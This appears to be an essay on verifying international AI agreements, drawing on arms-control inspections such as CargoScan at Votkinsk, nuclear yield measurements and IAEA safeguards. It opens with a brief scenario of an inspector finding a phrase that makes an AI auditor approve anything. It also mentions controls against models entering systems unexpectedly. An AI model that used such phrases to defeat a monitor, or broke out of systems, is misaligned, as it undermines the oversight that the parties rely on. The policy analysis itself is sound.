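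One compromise is to let the inspector choose any test from an agreed list without giving reasons, but require it to demonstrate a fault before rejecting a machine. This would suit an AI auditor built on an open-weight model, because the inspector can test its own copy privately, without revealing its methods to the host. If it found a phrase that made the auditor approve anything, it could show the phrase working and keep its search method secret. An inspector that only suspected a hidden behaviour could not demonstrate a fault, so it would have to accept the model or leave the agreement.

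### The gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, gave each side the right to monitor a missile plant in the other's country for thirteen years, until 2001. American inspectors arrived at the Soviet factory at Votkinsk in July 1988, and Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 and was still making its permitted look-alike, the SS-25, so the Americans wanted to X-ray the missiles as they left by rail. Their machine, CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. It was meant for railcars that both sides agreed held a missile above a certain length. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the two governments settled the requirements for CargoScan in a memorandum signed in December 1989. The Americans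 installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready.

The Soviet side did not agree that it was ready. In late February its officials raised concerns about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American commander answered them point by point and cited the treaty and the memorandum. The dispute then went through several stages, according to the Federation of American Scientists:

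1. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, and the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the problem.
2. On 9 March Soviet officials moved the railcar out and announced that more would leave without scans. The Americans photographed the missile and asked the hosts to open its canister, which they did. Two more railcars left that day after inspection by hand.
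3. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and each government sent a team of experts to Votkinsk.
4. The experts spent five days on the procedures and technical problems. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to do its job.
5. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning railcars.

The Soviets objected on grounds of secrecy, control and safety, which are among any host's concerns. The tape might have carried an image out of the country, and the operating procedures determined who could use a foreign machine on Soviet soil and how. Yet the officials opened the canister on 9 March when the Americans invoked their right to look inside. The hosts seem to have worried more about a machine that kept recordings than about inspectors seeing a missile.

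Even after the December memorandum, the two sides disputed whether the scanner was ready for use. An agreement on an AI auditor could fail in the same way if the parties approve the model, the prompt and the permitted answers, but the inspector considers the auditor operational while the host still has questions about its memory. They could avoid this by writing down which tests the auditor must pass, who signs off on them, and what happens to the host's records in the meantime. The hosts at Votkinsk lost patience after the missile had waited eight days, and an AI developer with a model ready for release might not wait that long.

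Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, describes the affair as a rare low point in the inspections. It ended quickly because both governments wanted the treaty to survive and had a way to talk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors were already passing problems up to their governments in the first year, and the governments took them to a joint commission in Geneva. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds that success in resolving such disputes often depended more on politics than on technical matters.

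A later dispute over the same treaty ended differently. In December 2018 Russia said it would not let the United States inspect a new cruise missile that Washington considered illegal, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). Russia maintained that the missile's range put it outside the treaty. The treaty's thirteen years of inspection rights had run out in 2001, so the United States could request an inspection but not require one. It left the treaty in 2019.

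Watching a gate with people also took a large staff. Each side could keep about 30 inspectors on site, or some 10,950 person-days a year. That equals three-quarters of the IAEA's fieldwork worldwide in 2023, though the Votkinsk figure also includes days off and support staff. The treaty had the host build permanent housing and the inspecting side pay for it. In Utah, the Soviet side paid for a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about 2.5 acres, and a nurse on the team recalled that they had to ask a day ahead to leave and needed an escort.

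### Reciprocity and veto

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors at Magna. Each side had inspectors at the other's plant, which gave both hosts a reason to behave well. It also made inspection easier to accept, since each government got something in return. The inspector's veto over the equipment's design is the other check on a host.

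Reciprocity can persuade a state to open a secret site to foreign measurement, as it did in nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the power of underground tests in 1974, but the United States delayed ratification because it doubted that it could verify the limit. In 1988 each side let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. According to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2020), the American team at the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk put a cable in the ground near the nuclear device and timed how fast the explosion crushed it, which gave a good estimate of the yield. The Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada. The results led to additional verification measures, and the United States ratified the treaty in December 1990.

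Inspections can also stop when one side believes access is no longer reciprocal. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but the pandemic halted them in March 2020. When the United States sought to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions on flights and visas prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. The United States disputed this. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without any further inspections. No treaty now gives either country the right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

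Most states that accept nuclear inspections never carry any out. A country without nuclear weapons that lets the IAEA into its power plants has no right to inspect the IAEA or the countries that have the weapons. It accepts partly because the same inspectors visit its neighbours, and partly because NPT members promise help with civil nuclear technology in return. A host can therefore accept inspections without the right to inspect others if it receives some other benefit and its competitors are under the same rules.

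These forces vary among the possible parties to an AI agreement:

| Parties | Does the host inspect in return? | Can the host refuse the equipment? | Can the inspector reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and AI company | No | Yes, if the scheme is voluntary | Yes, but with little effect unless the law penalises the company |
| Two rival companies | It could, if both agreed | Yes | Yes |
| United States and China | Yes, under a two-way agreement | Yes | Yes |

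A government that regulates a company has to offer something in place of reciprocity, such as permission to sell the model, government contracts or protection from lawsuits. It could also treat every developer alike, as the IAEA does with states, so that each company knows its rivals have accepted the same interruption and risk. But a company that helps design the equipment and can refuse it may hold out for a weak version, and a government without legal powers can do little to stop it.

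Rival companies could agree to inspect each other on equal terms, perhaps through a shared auditor that releases only agreed verdicts. Each would have as much to lose from a leak as the other, so both would want a strict barrier. But a rival would also know best what to look for. A short answer about how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work, while another state's inspector might not know how to use it. The companies might also breach competition law if they exchanged too much information.

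The United States and China come closest to the position of the two sides at Votkinsk and Magna. Both have leading AI developers, so each would be both host and inspector. Washington has also already required a private company to admit a rival country's inspectors, since Hercules owned the Magna plant. However, the exchange is even only if each side has about as much to lose. If American models are ahead, their developers risk more from a leak than Chinese developers do, and may press Washington to refuse. A side that expects to catch up may prefer to wait. Neither the planned alert line nor the exchange of testing practices lets either country's inspectors into the other's data centres.

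### What AI developers accept now

AI companies in the United States already let the government test some models before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). An evaluator can learn a good deal by questioning a model without reading its weights.

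The government also has a framework for reviewing new models, but in August it refused to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that under the president's order the framework is not a licensing requirement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. The testing procedure does not need to be secret, but the test questions do, because a developer could otherwise train its model on the answers.

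On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each company promised to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December. Each will also announce its plans to introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum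 standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

The reported commitments don't specify whether the auditors will read code, logs and weights or only interview staff and review documents, or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they also set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire its auditor on the last day of December and hold its board review a month later without a completed audit.

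The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the government has no stated right to reject one, much as if the host in an arms-control agreement hired its own inspectors. This is weak inspection, but it requires six developers to decide what an outsider may see, and their answers could become the basis for stricter rules. Anthropic has gone a little further on the technical side by taking part in the UK AI Security Institute's trial of confidential tests on protected processors, but nobody has made a similar arrangement a condition of releasing a model.

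### The case that preparation is enough

Baker argues that three main obstacles to verifying an AI treaty, including secrecy, can be reduced to levels that states accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states have disclosed where their civil nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. If engineers can develop ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them, the remaining secrecy concern would be having inspectors near sensitive equipment, which nuclear states have also accepted.

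The second obstacle is the burden of inspections, in both money and interruptions. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting the chips in large data centres would burden states no more than nuclear safeguards already do. The third is the lack of precedent and legal authority. The proposed remedy is to start with a limited system whose powers can grow. The IAEA's inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the two superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones, which mattered more.

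*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion from less favourable assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that AI methods improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies use the technology for secret work. The researchers still expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though they judge it impossible today. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify.

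Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. A host's own data centres would commit to records of their computations, using protected chips or devices on the network, and the neutral centre would check the records without showing them to either side. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips could be ready after several months of concentrated work, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Baker's analysis, by contrast, relies on mechanisms built into the chips.

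Harack and colleagues also suggest ways to make consent easier. States can keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors visiting the data centres do not see the military sites. They can phase in an agreement, or delay checks on computations until the results are less sensitive. Interviews and other checks that rely on people could start before any equipment is in use, though the researchers would not let an agreement depend on them alone. Without political will from governments, the researchers expect AI computing to stay largely unverifiable.

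### The case that nobody has accepted a machine like this

A sceptic could still doubt that these precedents apply, because none let inspectors look inside a nuclear weapon. CargoScan came closest to doing so, but it measured a rocket stage, and the missile in Lifflander's account did not yet have its warhead. Other treaty inspectors have counted warheads under covers, sealed containers and timed how quickly an explosion crushed a cable. They distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25 by taking neutron readings outside the missile canisters. Under New START, they could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

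In each case the instrument collected information the host could safely reveal. No host has agreed under a treaty to let a machine record a warhead's full radiation signature and rely on a barrier to keep it secret. The British and American measurements on real warheads are not exceptions, because those hosts did not depend on the barrier to protect the signature. An AI auditor that reads a developer's weights and code would take in the secret itself, so it is more like the machine that no host has accepted under a treaty than like a seal or a gate.

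Supporters can answer that no treaty has called for such a machine, so no host has refused one under a treaty either. The Trilateral Initiative lost its political backing before the parties could decide whether to use their machine. Weapons states also keep warheads in their own custody, while AI developers often run their models on rented computers. A developer that already trusts a cloud provider's locks and protected processors with its weights has accepted part of the risk, though it chose that provider and can sue it.

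A stronger answer is that inspectors may not need such a machine for most rules. Physical access can replace much of the reading:

| Rule | What an inspector could check without reading secrets | What would still need an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computation in one training run | Number of chips, electricity use, hashes of network traffic | Whether separate jobs belong to one run |
| Test every model before release | The model's answers to the test questions | Whether the tested model is the one in use, if hashes are not enough |
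| No training on a forbidden collection | Very little | The training data itself |

The substitution works well for the first rule, because an inspector could count chips much as inspectors counted missiles. It works fairly well for the second, because developers already let customers question their models. It fails for the third rule and for any rule about what employees do with a model inside the company. In those cases, either hosts would have to accept a machine that reads their files or the parties would have to give up the rule.

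An agreement could begin with chips and tests, then add a file-reading auditor after both sides had used the simpler equipment for a few years. The host could first run the auditor on old records whose secrets had lost their value. One measurement at Semipalatinsk and one in Nevada were enough to change what the Soviet and US governments would sign.

But a limited system does not grow by itself. Governments greatly strengthened the IAEA's powers only after Iraq's hidden programme had come close to producing a weapon, a case Baker counts among the influential failures of nuclear verification. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule, 17 years before the dispute in which the Americans needed them. The negotiators of a first AI agreement could include a procedure for adding new equipment and a rule that existing inspections continue until a replacement takes over. A host that would refuse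 a file-reading auditor today might accept a clause that only obliges it to negotiate over one.
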